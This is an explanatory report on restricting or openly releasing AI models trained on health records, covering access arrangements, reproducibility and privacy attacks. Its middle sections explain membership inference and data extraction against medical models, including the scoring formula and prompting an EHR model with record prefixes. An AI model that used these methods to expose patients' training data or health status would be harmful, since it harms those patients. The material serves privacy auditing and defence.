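# Restricted access or public release for AI models trained on health records: misuse risk and reproducibility

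## What does it mean to restrict a model trained on health records?

An AI model trained on health records is a computer program that has learned statistical patterns from the diagnoses, test results, clinical notes or scans of many patients. Those patterns are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model's output fits the records. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Restricting a model means setting conditions on who may have the weights, or on who may use the model without having them. Some developers do this to protect a product, and others do it to protect patients, because a trained model can leak parts of its training data.

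Delphi-2M predicts future diagnoses from past ones. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. They turned each person's record into a sequence of diagnosis codes, each with the age at which it first appeared, and added sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. They adapted GPT-2, an early language model that predicts the next fragment of a text, to predict the next diagnosis and the time until it occurs. Given a patient's history, Delphi-2M returns a daily rate for each of 1,256 diseases and for death. The AUC, a common measure of such predictions, shows how well a model ranks people who fall ill above those who do not, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 on participants held out of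 its training, and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead.

Merlin is a model that analyses three-dimensional CT scans of the abdomen. Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024) trained it on 15,331 scans from one academic medical centre, pairing each scan with the radiologist's report and the diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit. The trained model can flag findings such as an enlarged spleen. With further training, it can also draft sections of a report or estimate who will develop diabetes or another chronic disease within five years.

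Merlin's developers published the model's weights, code and a dataset, but Delphi-2M's weights are available only through UK Biobank's access procedures. Borfitz (2025), in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk*, gives privacy as the reason for the restriction, although Tomas Fitzgerald, one of Delphi-2M's developers, told Borfitz that identifying individuals was "difficult to imagine".

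### What there is to share

"Sharing a model" can mean releasing the paper, the code, the weights, the training data, the model's predictions for particular patients, or derived data. Derived data is anything computed from patient records, such as processed tables, labels, synthetic records or embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a patient or a scan). Developers can release or withhold each of these separately. The Decoder's *Delphi-2M predicts disease risks for over 1000 conditions using health records* reports that Delphi-2M's code is on GitHub, while the model itself falls under UK Biobank's access rules. The developers of DeepCORO-CLIP, a model that reads X-ray films of the heart's arteries, kept the patient data private but put the weights online for anyone, according to their paper, *A multiview video–text model detects obstructive coronary stenosis*.

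Derived data is the least clear-cut of these categories. Shmatko and colleagues used Delphi-2M to generate 400,000 artificial life histories and trained a second model on those alone, so the second model never processed a real patient's record. The artificial histories were no more similar to the training data than other participants' records were. But they are still computed indirectly from patient records, and the data custodian, the body that holds the records and controls what is released, decides whether they may circulate freely.

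### De-identified data

Most developers train on de-identified data, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed. A person may still be recognisable, because an unusual diagnosis, an age and a district can together point to one patient. Custodians and developers therefore often make the remaining details less specific. *OpenMHC* (2026) describes a dataset for research on wearable devices, whose developers removed the postcode field and kept only the state or territory and a rounded measure of how rural the area is. They also merged racial and ethnic categories into larger groups and dropped four rare outcomes. Merlin's developers manually reviewed 25,494 scans and reports for personal health information before releasing them.

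The legal tests for whether health data still identify a patient differ between the United States and the European Union, as Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the record holder removes 18 categories of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is personal data if anyone could reasonably link it to a person. Only anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. Pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, generally remain personal data, so a dataset that is de-identified under HIPAA can still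 be subject to the GDPR.

### The forms of access

Developers have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. These differ mainly in where the weights end up, which largely determines whether anyone can take them back.

| Form of access | Who holds the weights | Can the developer or custodian withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|
| Open download | Anyone who downloads them | No; existing copies stay in use |
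| Click-through terms | Anyone who accepts the terms | For new downloads only; existing copies stay with their holders |
| Approval with a signed data use agreement (DUA) | Approved users | On paper: it can end approval and demand deletion, but depends on the user to comply |
| Partner-only access under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | The developer and its partners | On paper, as the contract provides |
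| Queries through a hosted interface | The developer or its hosting company | Yes, at once; users keep the outputs they already have |
| Use only inside a secure research environment | The operator of the environment | Yes, by closing the account; approved exports stay outside |
| No access | The developer | There is no outside access to withdraw |

Stanford MIMI Group's *Merlin* page on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, offers the model's weights for open download under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on openly released models in general, stresses that developers cannot contain such a model after release and that others can retrain it to get around its built-in safeguards.

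With click-through terms, users accept conditions on screen, usually without anyone reviewing the request. The *OpenMHC* developers distribute their data this way, and model weights can be distributed the same way. Some developers require more than accepting terms on screen. To access Stanford Shah Lab's *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, a model trained on the de-identified records of 2.57 million patients, users must accept a credentialed health data licence and supply a link proving that they have completed a research ethics course.

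When a model requires a signed data use agreement (DUA), a person or committee can normally refuse access. Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues (2023), in *Medical AI Research Foundations*, placed models for chest X-rays and pathology slides on PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data, where only credentialed users who sign the agreement can open the files. Some developers instead tie access to the model to access to its training data. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) describes a model trained on Taiwan's national health insurance records and promises the weights to researchers who independently obtain access to those records. UK Biobank controls Delphi-2M under a similar arrangement. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) makes a vaguer offer. It lists the weights of its model,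 PatientTPP, as "available by request" without stating the terms, while the training data require a commercial licence.

Partner-only access is the hardest form of restriction to document, because NDAs are usually private. *Navigating real-world challenges*, a pathology study funded by the drug company Roche, is close to a documented example. Its developers withhold the trained models, citing proprietary restrictions from the public–private collaboration. They do not mention an NDA, so the case shows that outsiders cannot get the models, but not which contract prevents it.

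In all of these arrangements, someone outside the development team can obtain a working copy of the model. With a hosted interface, the user instead sends a query over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Genetic Diagnosis and Discovery Enabled by Large Language Models* directs readers to a public interface of this kind for Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google. (This is not evidence that Med-PaLM 2 was trained on patient records.) Tonekaboni and colleagues class web applications, programming interfaces and downloadable weights together as "public release", which is reasonable for studying leaks but doesn't distinguish who holds the weights.

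A secure research environment is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers work on the records and staff check anything taken out. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries* describes models trained inside DataLoch, which holds records from NHS Lothian in Scotland. The paper gives the restricted clinical text as the reason for not openly releasing the weights. Even the code may need an export check, though it contains no patient data.

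A cardiac-arrest predictor from the company VUNO is at the most restricted end of the range. According to *Real-Time Machine Learning Model to Predict Cardiac Arrest Within 12 Hours*, the approved device's weights and preprocessing steps are proprietary. Hospitals can still use a model that is closed to researchers, since a manufacturer can sell a device without disclosing its contents.

### Four kinds of agreement

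Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and data use agreements (DUAs) impose different restrictions. Under an NDA, the recipient must keep what it receives confidential and use it only for a stated purpose. Companies typically use NDAs to protect trade secrets and unpublished work, and an NDA need not mention patients. A DUA sets out who may use the data or model, for what purpose, and with what duties, such as not trying to re-identify anyone. Signatories to a DUA can usually publish their findings freely, which an NDA may prevent.

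A material transfer agreement comes from laboratory science, where it governs the transfer of physical materials such as tissue samples or cell lines. It covers ownership, onward transfer and rights in whatever the recipient makes from the material, and some institutions use the same form for data or software. A licence grants permission to use a work that someone else owns in specified ways. A public licence such as MIT grants that permission to everyone, without a signature or a named recipient.

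The labels "licence" and "data use agreement" (DUA) are not fully reliable in practice. Azizi and colleagues' PhysioNet page lists a single document, "Additional Terms of Service", as both the licence and the DUA. Stanford Shah Lab's model page lists a Creative Commons non-commercial licence and, at the access gate, a separate health data licence, so users have two sets of terms to read. Tonekaboni and colleagues note that contracts and DUAs may add safeguards but do not replace statutory duties.

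### Three ways to check a model

Scientists use "reproducibility" for at least three different checks, and each one needs different materials.

The narrowest way to reproduce a study is to rerun the same analysis with the same data and code and check that the results match. This catches programming errors and misreporting. It is feasible for Merlin, because its developers released nearly all of the 25,528 scans they had collected and training took only about 160 hours on a single graphics processor. Outsiders cannot do the same for Stanford's health-record models. Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025) announced 20 such models together with three datasets covering 25,991 patients, about one per cent as many as the 2.57 million whose records were used to train one model.

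A second kind of check repeats the study on new data. Another team collects its own records, trains a model by the published method and tests whether the finding holds. This requires good documentation and preferably the code, but not access to the original weights or patient data. Shmatko and colleagues did something between these two checks when they retrained Delphi-2M four times on different divisions of the UK Biobank data. This shows that the result does not depend on one lucky split, but the cohort and the researchers were the same each time.

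External validation tests the finished, unchanged model on patients from a place or period it was not built on. This requires the model's weights but not its training data. Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M, without changing its parameters, on records of 1.93 million people in Denmark, and Fitzgerald described the loss of accuracy to Borfitz as "very marginal". Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin on 44,098 scans from three other sites. On one task, spotting 30 findings without further training, its F1 score (which combines missed findings and false alarms, with 1 as the best value) was 0.741 on internal scans and 0.647 on external ones. A drop that large is a good reason to validate models externally. However, both tests involved members of the development teams, so validation on external patients does not guarantee independent testers.

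### How open healthcare models are

*Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, Abioye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed count of what developers release. Its updated search runs to September 2026, and it records the weights, licence, training code and training data of 45 models. It also applies the Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard that requires complete code, weights under an approved open licence, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build an equivalent system.

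| What developers released | Models (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Weights without a gate | 23 |
| Weights behind a gate | 19 |
| Weights in part | 1 |
| No weights | 2 |
| Weights under an approved open-source licence | 16 |
| Approved licence and no gate | 15 |
| Full training code | about 12 |
| Full training data | 2 |
| All requirements of the Open Source AI Definition | 0 |

So only a third of these models are free to download and reuse without conditions, and the licence alone does not reliably show which ones. Prov-GigaPath, a pathology model, has a permissive licence, but its access form limits users to research. Four other pathology models, all gated, have licences that forbid users to distribute adapted versions, although a main reason for releasing a model is to let others adapt it to local patients and share the result. Developers also change their terms between versions, as the company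 Paige did when it released its Virchow model under a permissive licence and the successor under a much tighter one.

The overall share of ungated models in the survey is weak evidence about how developers treat models trained on patient histories. Alkaeed and colleagues included only models with a citable paper, preprint or model card, so anything a company built and never described is missing. They used one category for every kind of gate, so a click-through form counts the same as a signed DUA, and they did not record NDAs. Five of the 45 models are general-purpose, such as Llama 2, and others were trained on published biomedical articles, where patient privacy is hardly a reason to restrict access. Only four are in the group for clinical text and health records, which is too few to estimate a rate. Two of those four have public weights, and the other two are the only models in the survey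 whose developers released no weights. The table also omits Delphi-2M and Stanford's record models.

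## What can a model reveal about the patients it was trained on?

Each record in the training data changes a model's weights a little, and for some records the change is large enough for an outsider to detect. An attacker may then be able to work out from the model's behaviour whether its training data included a given person (membership inference), or get the model to reproduce all or part of a training record (extraction). Any model that returns predictions may be open to membership inference, while extraction mainly concerns generative models, which produce text, images or sequences of medical codes.

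### Why models memorise unusual records

Researchers say a model has memorised a record if its output for that record depends on whether the record was in the training data. A training set might contain 10,000 X-rays of ordinary pneumonia and one of a rare tumour. If the developers train the model without one of the pneumonia images, its predictions hardly change, because the other 9,999 show the same pattern. If they train it without the tumour image, it has no example of that tumour, and its prediction for the image may change a lot.

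*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work by Feldman and Zhang suggesting that a model must memorise some records to reach the best possible accuracy. Medical data have a long tail of conditions and combinations of conditions that each affect very few patients. A future patient may resemble only one person in the training set, and a model that has not closely fitted that person's record will probably make a wrong prediction for the future patient. If this is right, even careful training cannot remove memorisation without reducing accuracy, and most of the memorisation will be of rare records.

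Models other than large neural networks can also memorise training data. Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models of each of three types on emergency-department records, using a random half of the patients for each model. They then compared the predictions of models trained with and without a given patient's data. Including the patient detectably changed the prediction for 93.5% of training records in random forests, an older method that combines many decision trees, compared with 3.6% in neural networks and 0.8% in logistic regression.

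### Membership inference as a test between two hypotheses

Suppose an attacker has someone's chest X-ray and submits it to a diagnostic model, which returns a 90% probability of pneumonia. Models tend to be slightly more confident on records from their training data, but a confident answer proves little by itself, because some X-rays are easy to read. So the attacker compares the hypothesis that the training data included this X-ray with the hypothesis that they did not.

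To do this, the attacker needs reference models, which are similar models trained on similar data. In the fullest version of the attack, some reference models are trained on the X-ray and others are not. The attacker uses them to estimate how confident a model would be in each case, then checks which case makes the observed confidence more likely.

In a study that *Nature* published in June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, turned this test into a measure of how exposed each record is. They convert a model's confidence p into a score, ln(p/(1 − p)), because such scores roughly follow a bell curve. For a given record, let μ1 and σ1 be the mean and standard deviation of the scores from models trained on it, and let μ0 and σ0 be the same quantities for models trained without it. The success of the attack on that record is then:

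AUC = Φ((μ1 − μ0) / √(σ1² + σ0²))

Here Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The formula comes from drawing one score from each group of models and subtracting the second from the first. The difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μ1 − μ0 and variance σ1² + σ0², and the AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the AUC is Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41), or about 0.92, so a model trained on the record would give the higher score in about 92% of such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

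### How often a positive result is right

How often an attacker's positive results are correct depends partly on how many of the people tested were in the training data, so an AUC of 0.92 does not mean that 92% are correct. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 (1%) were in the training data, and the attack finds half of those 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,000 people (a false-positive rate of 0.1%), there are 99 false alarms, and 500 of the 599 positive results, or about 83%, are correct. If the false-positive rate is 1%, there are 990 false alarms, and only about 34% of the positive results are correct.

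The formula shows how exposed the records would have to be for an attack to do this well. The figures in the table hold if all candidates have the same pair of bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker sets the threshold to identify half of the members.

| Distance between the means | AUC | False-positive rate | Positive results that are right, if 1% are members |
|---|---|---|---|
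| 2.0 | 0.92 | 2.3% | 18% |
| 2.3 | 0.95 | 1% | 34% |
| 3.1 | 0.986 | 0.1% | 83% |

So an attacker who searches a large population needs records on which the attack's AUC is very close to 1, but an attacker with a single target may succeed with a much lower AUC. If there is already a 50% chance that a particular politician took part in a study, and an attack finds half of all members with a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result is right about 98% of the time. Readers cannot tell from published attack results which situation applies, because neither the AUC nor the false-positive rate depends on the share of members among the candidates.

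### An audit of seven medical datasets

Knolle and colleagues applied their measure to seven datasets, two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, images of the back of the eye, electrocardiograms (ECGs) and emergency-department records. The smallest has about 16,500 images and the largest has 418,007 records from 201,213 patients. For each dataset, the team trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so any given patient was in the training data for about 100 models and absent for the rest. They kept each patient's records together because, in early trials, splitting the data by record had understated the risk for patients with several similar records. Each patient's score was the highest AUC among their records, since showing that one record was in the training data shows that the patient was too.

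The team also took steps against overfitting, which makes attacks easier, and the models' diagnostic accuracy was within a few percentage points of published results. Averaged over all records, the attacks did little better than guessing. Yet every dataset had a small group of highly exposed patients, and for some patients the attack was nearly perfect. If one patient in a thousand has an AUC of 1 (a perfect attack) and everyone else has 0.5 (guessing), the average is only 0.5005. A developer who tests only the average could therefore, in good faith, release a model that leaves a few patients almost fully exposed.

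Taking each patient's highest score inflates some of the results. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used the same method on small classifiers trained on top of existing chest X-ray encoders. Patients with many images appeared more exposed, but in most set-ups this effect nearly vanished when the researchers used the patient's average score or one random image. Chance does not explain scores near 1, though, because when Askari and Golnari assigned membership at random, 99% of patients scored below about 0.61. Pooling a patient's records can also help a real attacker. In *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models* (2021), attacks on models trained on clinical notes revealed more when they averaged over all of a patient's notes than when they used single notes.

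#### An attack on two public models

The attacker in the audit has many reference models. Knolle and colleagues also tested a less demanding attack on two chest X-ray models from TorchXRayVision, an open-source library. The library's developers had trained one on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford Hospital, and the other on MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Knolle and colleagues used a newer form of the attack that works with a single reference model, and they took a ready-made one, trained on a third dataset, from the same library. The attack can run on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. On 25,000 X-rays from each hospital, it reached an AUC of 0.61 against the CheXpert model and 0.65 against the MIMIC-CXR model.

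These figures are modest, and they probably overstate how well the attack picks out individuals. All the members came from one hospital and all the non-members from the other, so part of the signal may be a difference between the hospitals' images. Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, because they drew their non-members from other datasets. They found the most leakage in small or single-institution cohorts and less in large, diverse ones. They reasonably argue that linking a record to a contributing institution is itself a privacy risk, but such a link discloses less than showing which of a hospital's patients were in the training data.

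#### Larger models and longer training

Knolle and colleagues found that larger models exposed more patients. On the skin photographs, no patient had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest model. The share of patients at that level was about 1 in 10,000 with a larger model of the same type, and about 1 in 1,000 with a vision transformer, a newer and much larger design. It rose to about 1 in 10 when the team trained the same transformer on images of 128 × 128 pixels instead of 64 × 64. Because that last increase came from more detailed images, model size alone does not explain the exposure. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so the team counted each photograph as a separate patient. On CheXpert, the larger of the two datasets in this experiment, exposure also grew with model size but stayed lower.

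For the skin photographs, diagnostic accuracy rose along with exposure, as the long-tail argument would predict. But Askari and Golnari also found considerable leakage with no gain in accuracy. Using an encoder specialised in radiology, they trained two otherwise identical classifiers on CheXpert, one for 5 passes through the data and the other for 30. The attack's AUC was 0.694 for the first and 0.907 for the second, while accuracy on new patients was the same. About 59% of patients had a score of at least 0.9 with the longer training, against 3% with the shorter. The encoder's own training data had included CheXpert, which may have raised these figures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack on the longer-trained classifier identified about 12% of members. If 1% of candidates were members, a little over half of those it flagged would be members.

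Accuracy on rare cases may therefore require some memorisation, but developers can avoid part of it by stopping training earlier or using a simpler classifier. Knolle and colleagues also reduced exposure by training with differential privacy, which mathematically limits the influence of each record.

#### Which patients are most exposed

To see who bears the risk, Knolle and colleagues compared the most exposed 1% of records in each of four datasets with the whole dataset. Among the emergency-department records, patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared in this group more than twice as often as expected, Black patients 31% more often, and patients with a cancer diagnosis 18% more often. Among the mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, and images of extremely dense breasts more than 8 times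 as often. The mammography models had been trained only to estimate breast density, using labels that contained no information about tumours.

Most of the groups with the largest excess were small, contributing less than a fifth of a dataset's records. Rarity therefore seems to be at least part of the cause, and the results of Askari and Golnari support this. They measured how strongly each encoder captured a patient's sex, age and race, and found that this was almost no help in predicting who was exposed. Erasing most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could read did not reduce exposure either. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar images in the dataset were more exposed, but these features did not explain most of the variation between patients. Removing demographic details from a model may make it fairer, but developers should not expect this to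 protect patients.

### Prompting a health-record model

Someone can try to extract patient data from a model trained on medical histories by giving it the beginning of a patient's record and seeing what it generates next. The result can be hard to interpret. A good model should infer likely diagnoses from symptoms and test results, so a correct guess about a patient in the training data may come from general medical knowledge rather than memorization of the record.

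*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents six tests designed to separate the two. The team applied the tests to EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes. It was trained on data from MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset that other researchers can obtain, so the team could compare its output with the real records.

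They first prompted the model with either a patient's age or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record, and measured how closely the generated history matched the real one. Prompts with more information led to closer matches. But the best matches were short histories full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal values, which reveal little about any individual patient.

The team then looked for sensitive diagnoses. They removed codes directly related to the condition from each patient's prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged the record if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the continuations. When the prompt gave only the patient's age, they flagged no records.

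| Type of diagnosis | AUC, age only | AUC, 50 codes | Records flagged, 50 codes | Flagged records with the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

Even with 50 codes, the flags caught only 2% to 11% of the patients who had the diagnosis. General medical knowledge could also explain some of the flags. One patient's prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model often generated an HIV diagnosis, which a doctor might also suspect from that result. The researchers were more worried about a prompt describing a 48-year-old with a history of falls and a short emergency visit, for which the model generated alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. General knowledge might explain this too, since heavy drinkers fall more often.

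To test whether the model had memorised individual patients, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed the patient's age in the prompt and left everything else as it was. If the model stopped predicting the diagnosis after a small change in age, it had probably memorised that patient. In the two cases they detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the prediction stayed similar at nearby ages, which suggests the model had learned a general pattern. They also prompted the model with diagnoses that occur only once in the training data. Two of these produced worrying results, but both codes (dependence on sedatives, and a mild manic episode) already strongly imply the sensitive category.

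A membership test on 10,000 records found no significant difference between patients in the training data and others. This result is reassuring for the typical patient, but it is an average, and similar averages hid the highly exposed patients in the *Nature* audit. A stronger test would train many copies of EHRMamba2 on different halves of MIMIC-IV and score each patient separately.

### Copies of scans and text

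The evidence of extraction is much stronger for image generators. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, later published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) examined diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They trained the models on knee MRI scans, brain MRI scans, chest X-rays and CT images of plaques in the heart's arteries. Each model then generated as many images as it had been trained on. The models took no prompt, so a user needed no information about any patient. A separate network searched the output for copies of training images, including rotated and mirrored ones.

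On average, 37.2% of the training images were copied, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies. Copying was worst with the smallest dataset, which had 242 CT images, where 83% to 92% of the generated images were copies. With the 10,000 X-rays, 33% of the training images were copied, and 55% of the generated images were copies.

"Copy" here includes close likenesses as well as exact duplicates. Two experts each graded 50 of the copied X-rays. Each rejected 6, and they judged only 6 to 13 to be exact copies. Most of the rest differed in small structures such as vessels. Dar and colleagues also ran the search on 10,000 X-rays that the generator had never trained on, and it wrongly flagged about 6% of them as memorised. That is far below 33%, so the finding holds, but the headline averages are somewhat too high.

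Training the X-ray generator on more images sharply reduced the share it memorised but increased the total. With the number of passes through the data held constant, it memorised about 2,700 of 5,000 images, 3,300 of 10,000 and 3,500 of 20,000. Flipping and slightly rotating the X-rays during training had a larger effect, reducing the memorised share from 33% to 6%.

Synthetic records, which developers often propose as a safe substitute for real ones, can still contain copies of real data. Over half of the X-ray generator's output consisted of copies, although Delphi-2M's artificial life histories showed no sign of copying. A custodian therefore has to check each synthetic dataset against the real records used to train the model that produced it before approving its release.

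Text models can also retain memorised content through further training. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that after researchers fine-tuned Meditron-7B, a medical language model, for other tasks, it retained about 70% of the passages it had memorised. Those passages came from published guidelines and article abstracts, so no patient was at risk. But if models retain clinical notes in the same way, someone who adapts a released model and shares the result would pass on much of what the original had memorised.

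### What the attacker must know, and what leaks

The attacks described so far differ greatly in how much patient information the attacker must already have. An attacker needed none to run Dar and colleagues' generator, but needed dozens of codes from a real record to prompt EHRMamba2. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) criticises earlier tests of clinical language models for mainly studying attackers who already held part of the patient's note.

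In their 2026 paper on patient privacy, Tonekaboni and colleagues classify leaks by what information the attacker needs beforehand and what kind of information leaks. The prior information ranges from nothing about any particular patient to something linked to one person, such as a medication list or a scan. The leaked information can be linkable, such as a scan without a name, which could point to someone when combined with other sources, or identifiable, which points to a person more directly. They illustrate this with invented scenarios, five of which fit into a grid.

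| What the attacker needs | Linkable information leaks | Identifiable information leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about a particular patient | A generic prompt returns a near-copy of a real brain scan; a request for an example triage note returns a real one without a name | No scenario |
| Information linked to one patient | A tissue slide reveals that the patient was in a breast cancer cohort | A hospital's writing assistant inserts another patient's name; rare test results bring up a past patient's distinctive treatment |

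Their sixth scenario, in which hospitals reuse old records to train AI without asking patients for consent again, is more about permission than leakage.

The grid helps to rank risks. Anyone who can run the model can exploit a leak in the top row, so open release exposes it to the most people. A leak in the bottom row requires access to information about the patient, which may limit it to hospital staff, relatives or buyers of stolen data. The boundary between the rows is not sharp, however. In the triage-note scenario, which Tonekaboni and colleagues put in the top row, the prompt gives a woman's approximate age, the hospital, the month of her visit and her symptoms. But a person who had gathered those clues from one woman's social media posts would be using information about a particular patient.

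They also point out that an attacker who generates a realistic record does not know whether it is real, because language models sometimes produce text that closely matches a document they never trained on. To confirm that the record belongs to a patient, the attacker has to compare it with known records or use membership inference, so extraction often depends on a successful membership test.

### Does an attacker who holds the record gain anything?

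Membership inference normally starts with a record of the person. In *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the EHRMamba2 tests, told MIT News that there is very little risk if an attacker must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. "Why would I need to attack a large foundation model for more?" Ghassemi asked. Thieves also have easier ways to get health records, such as data breaches. MIT News reported that US authorities had recorded 747 health data breaches affecting more than 500 people each in the previous 24 months.

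The objection is convincing for the kind of extraction examined in the EHRMamba2 tests. Someone with 50 codes from a patient's hospital record already knows a great deal, and the model adds only an uncertain guess. The objection is weaker for membership inference, because the record the attacker holds may not reveal the patient's illness. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from routine blood tests whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. A blood test alone does not show that someone has cancer, but learning that the person was in the training set would, because everyone in it had cancer.

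The attacker does not always need the complete record. Knolle and colleagues repeated their audit of the emergency-department models using only 20 of the 64 items in each record, including age, sex, main complaints and vital signs on arrival. They also attacked the ECG models using only one of the usual twelve leads, or traces, in a recording. The attacks were less successful overall, but some patients remained highly exposed in both tests.

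A model's predictions on records it never trained on can also give some evidence that the patient's earlier records were in the training set. In their study of memorisation bias, Knolle and colleagues tested whether training on a patient's old records changed the model's predictions for that patient's later ones. With the random forest, it did for 2.25% of later emergency-department records. In a large ECG dataset, they detected the effect in some recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record. They needed 100 models trained with the patient's records and 100 trained without them to find these differences, so this is not yet a practical attack on a single released model. But it weakens the assumption that an attacker must have the exact record from the training set.

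Whether a person's membership in the training data discloses an illness depends mostly on who else was in it. In Ntumba's report for Imperial College London, Ben Glocker, a co-author of the *Nature* audit, explains that membership of a broad population may reveal little, while membership of a disease-specific group can be a direct signal. For Delphi-2M, a positive membership test would show that someone joined UK Biobank. For Merlin, it would show that a person had an abdominal CT scan at a particular medical centre, which is more private but does not identify a disease. For a model trained only on breast cancer patients, it would reveal the diagnosis. Many cohorts lie in between, because researchers often include healthy people for comparison. If only half of a cohort had the disease, even a certain membership result would imply a 50% chance that the person had it. An attacker can usually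 tell which case applies from the developer's published description of the training data.

Moritz Knolle gave a hypothetical example of the possible consequences in TUM's *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026). A former cancer patient who donated data to research applies for private insurance years later. The insurer has learned from a data broker's risk profile that the applicant's records helped train a tumour model, and charges a higher premium without explaining why. None of the studies discussed here documents such an attack outside research.

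An insurer in this position could act on a positive result without being certain it was right. Suppose 1% of applicants were in the cancer cohort and a positive result was right 34% of the time, as in the weaker of the two attacks worked through earlier. A flagged applicant would be 34 times as likely as the average applicant to have been in the cohort, which could be enough for the insurer to raise their premium. About two-thirds of flagged applicants would not have been in the cohort, and they would have no way of knowing why they were paying more.

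## What other misuse could public release make easier?

An insurer can run a model on an applicant's own records and set the premium by the result, without knowing whether the applicant was in the training data. People can also use a research model for care that nobody tested it for, use its name to commit fraud, or download it and remove its safeguards. None of this requires a leak of training data. Of these misuses, only the fraud has a well-documented case involving a model trained on health records, and nobody had released that model.

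### Scoring people without their consent

To score someone with Delphi-2M, a company would need the person's dated diagnoses and a few details such as body mass index and smoking status. A health insurer can find many of the diagnoses in its claims, and a life insurer can ask for the details on an application form. An employer would usually have to get this information from the worker or buy it. To use Merlin, a company would need the person's abdominal CT scan, which few organisations outside hospitals hold.

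Such scores can do harm even when they are accurate. Insurance works because many people share the cost of illness without knowing who will fall ill. For this reason, the developers of life2vec, a Danish model that predicts events in people's lives, say that nobody should ever use it for insurance (Social Complexity Lab, 2023). Metcalf and Sadowski (2024) add in *Asserting the public interest in health data* that people outside the dataset can also be harmed. A model can learn from one group of patients which traits predict disease, and an insurer can then apply the model to customers in another country. Removing names from the training records does not protect those customers.

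Companies in the insurance sector have already sought health records for this kind of work. Das (2023) reported in *Health data donated for medical research shared with insurance firms* that UK Biobank gave them data several times between 2020 and 2023. One recipient, the consultancy ReMark International, wanted to build an algorithm to predict disease and death. UK Biobank replied that participants had agreed to health-related research by private firms. It stopped approving applications from insurance companies in January 2025, according to its *Participant newsletter 2024/25*.

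Das found no suggestion that insurers had used the data to decide on individual policies, and Metcalf and Sadowski do not describe an insurer or employer scoring people with a released health-record model. This misuse is therefore still conjecture.

### What the law already forbids

US law protects people better against discrimination based on an illness they have than on one they may develop. *The Americans with Disabilities Act and Discrimination Based on Predictive Health Data* (Hoffman, 2017) explains that the act covers workers who have a disability, have a record of one, or whose employer believes they are currently impaired. The act's ban on discrimination would therefore not stop an American football club from dropping a healthy player because its data predicted back trouble.

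The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) protects healthy people, but only against the use of genetic information in employment and health insurance. Metcalf and Sadowski point out that life and disability insurers may still use genetic data. Delphi-2M's inputs are not genetic, so GINA would probably not stop an employer from using its predictions. Health insurers have less freedom, because the Affordable Care Act bars those selling individual and small-group policies from charging people more for poor health.

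In the UK, an agreement between the government and the Association of British Insurers strictly limits insurers' use of predictive genetic tests, with an exception for high-value policies. It does not cover predictions made from diagnoses and smoking habits.

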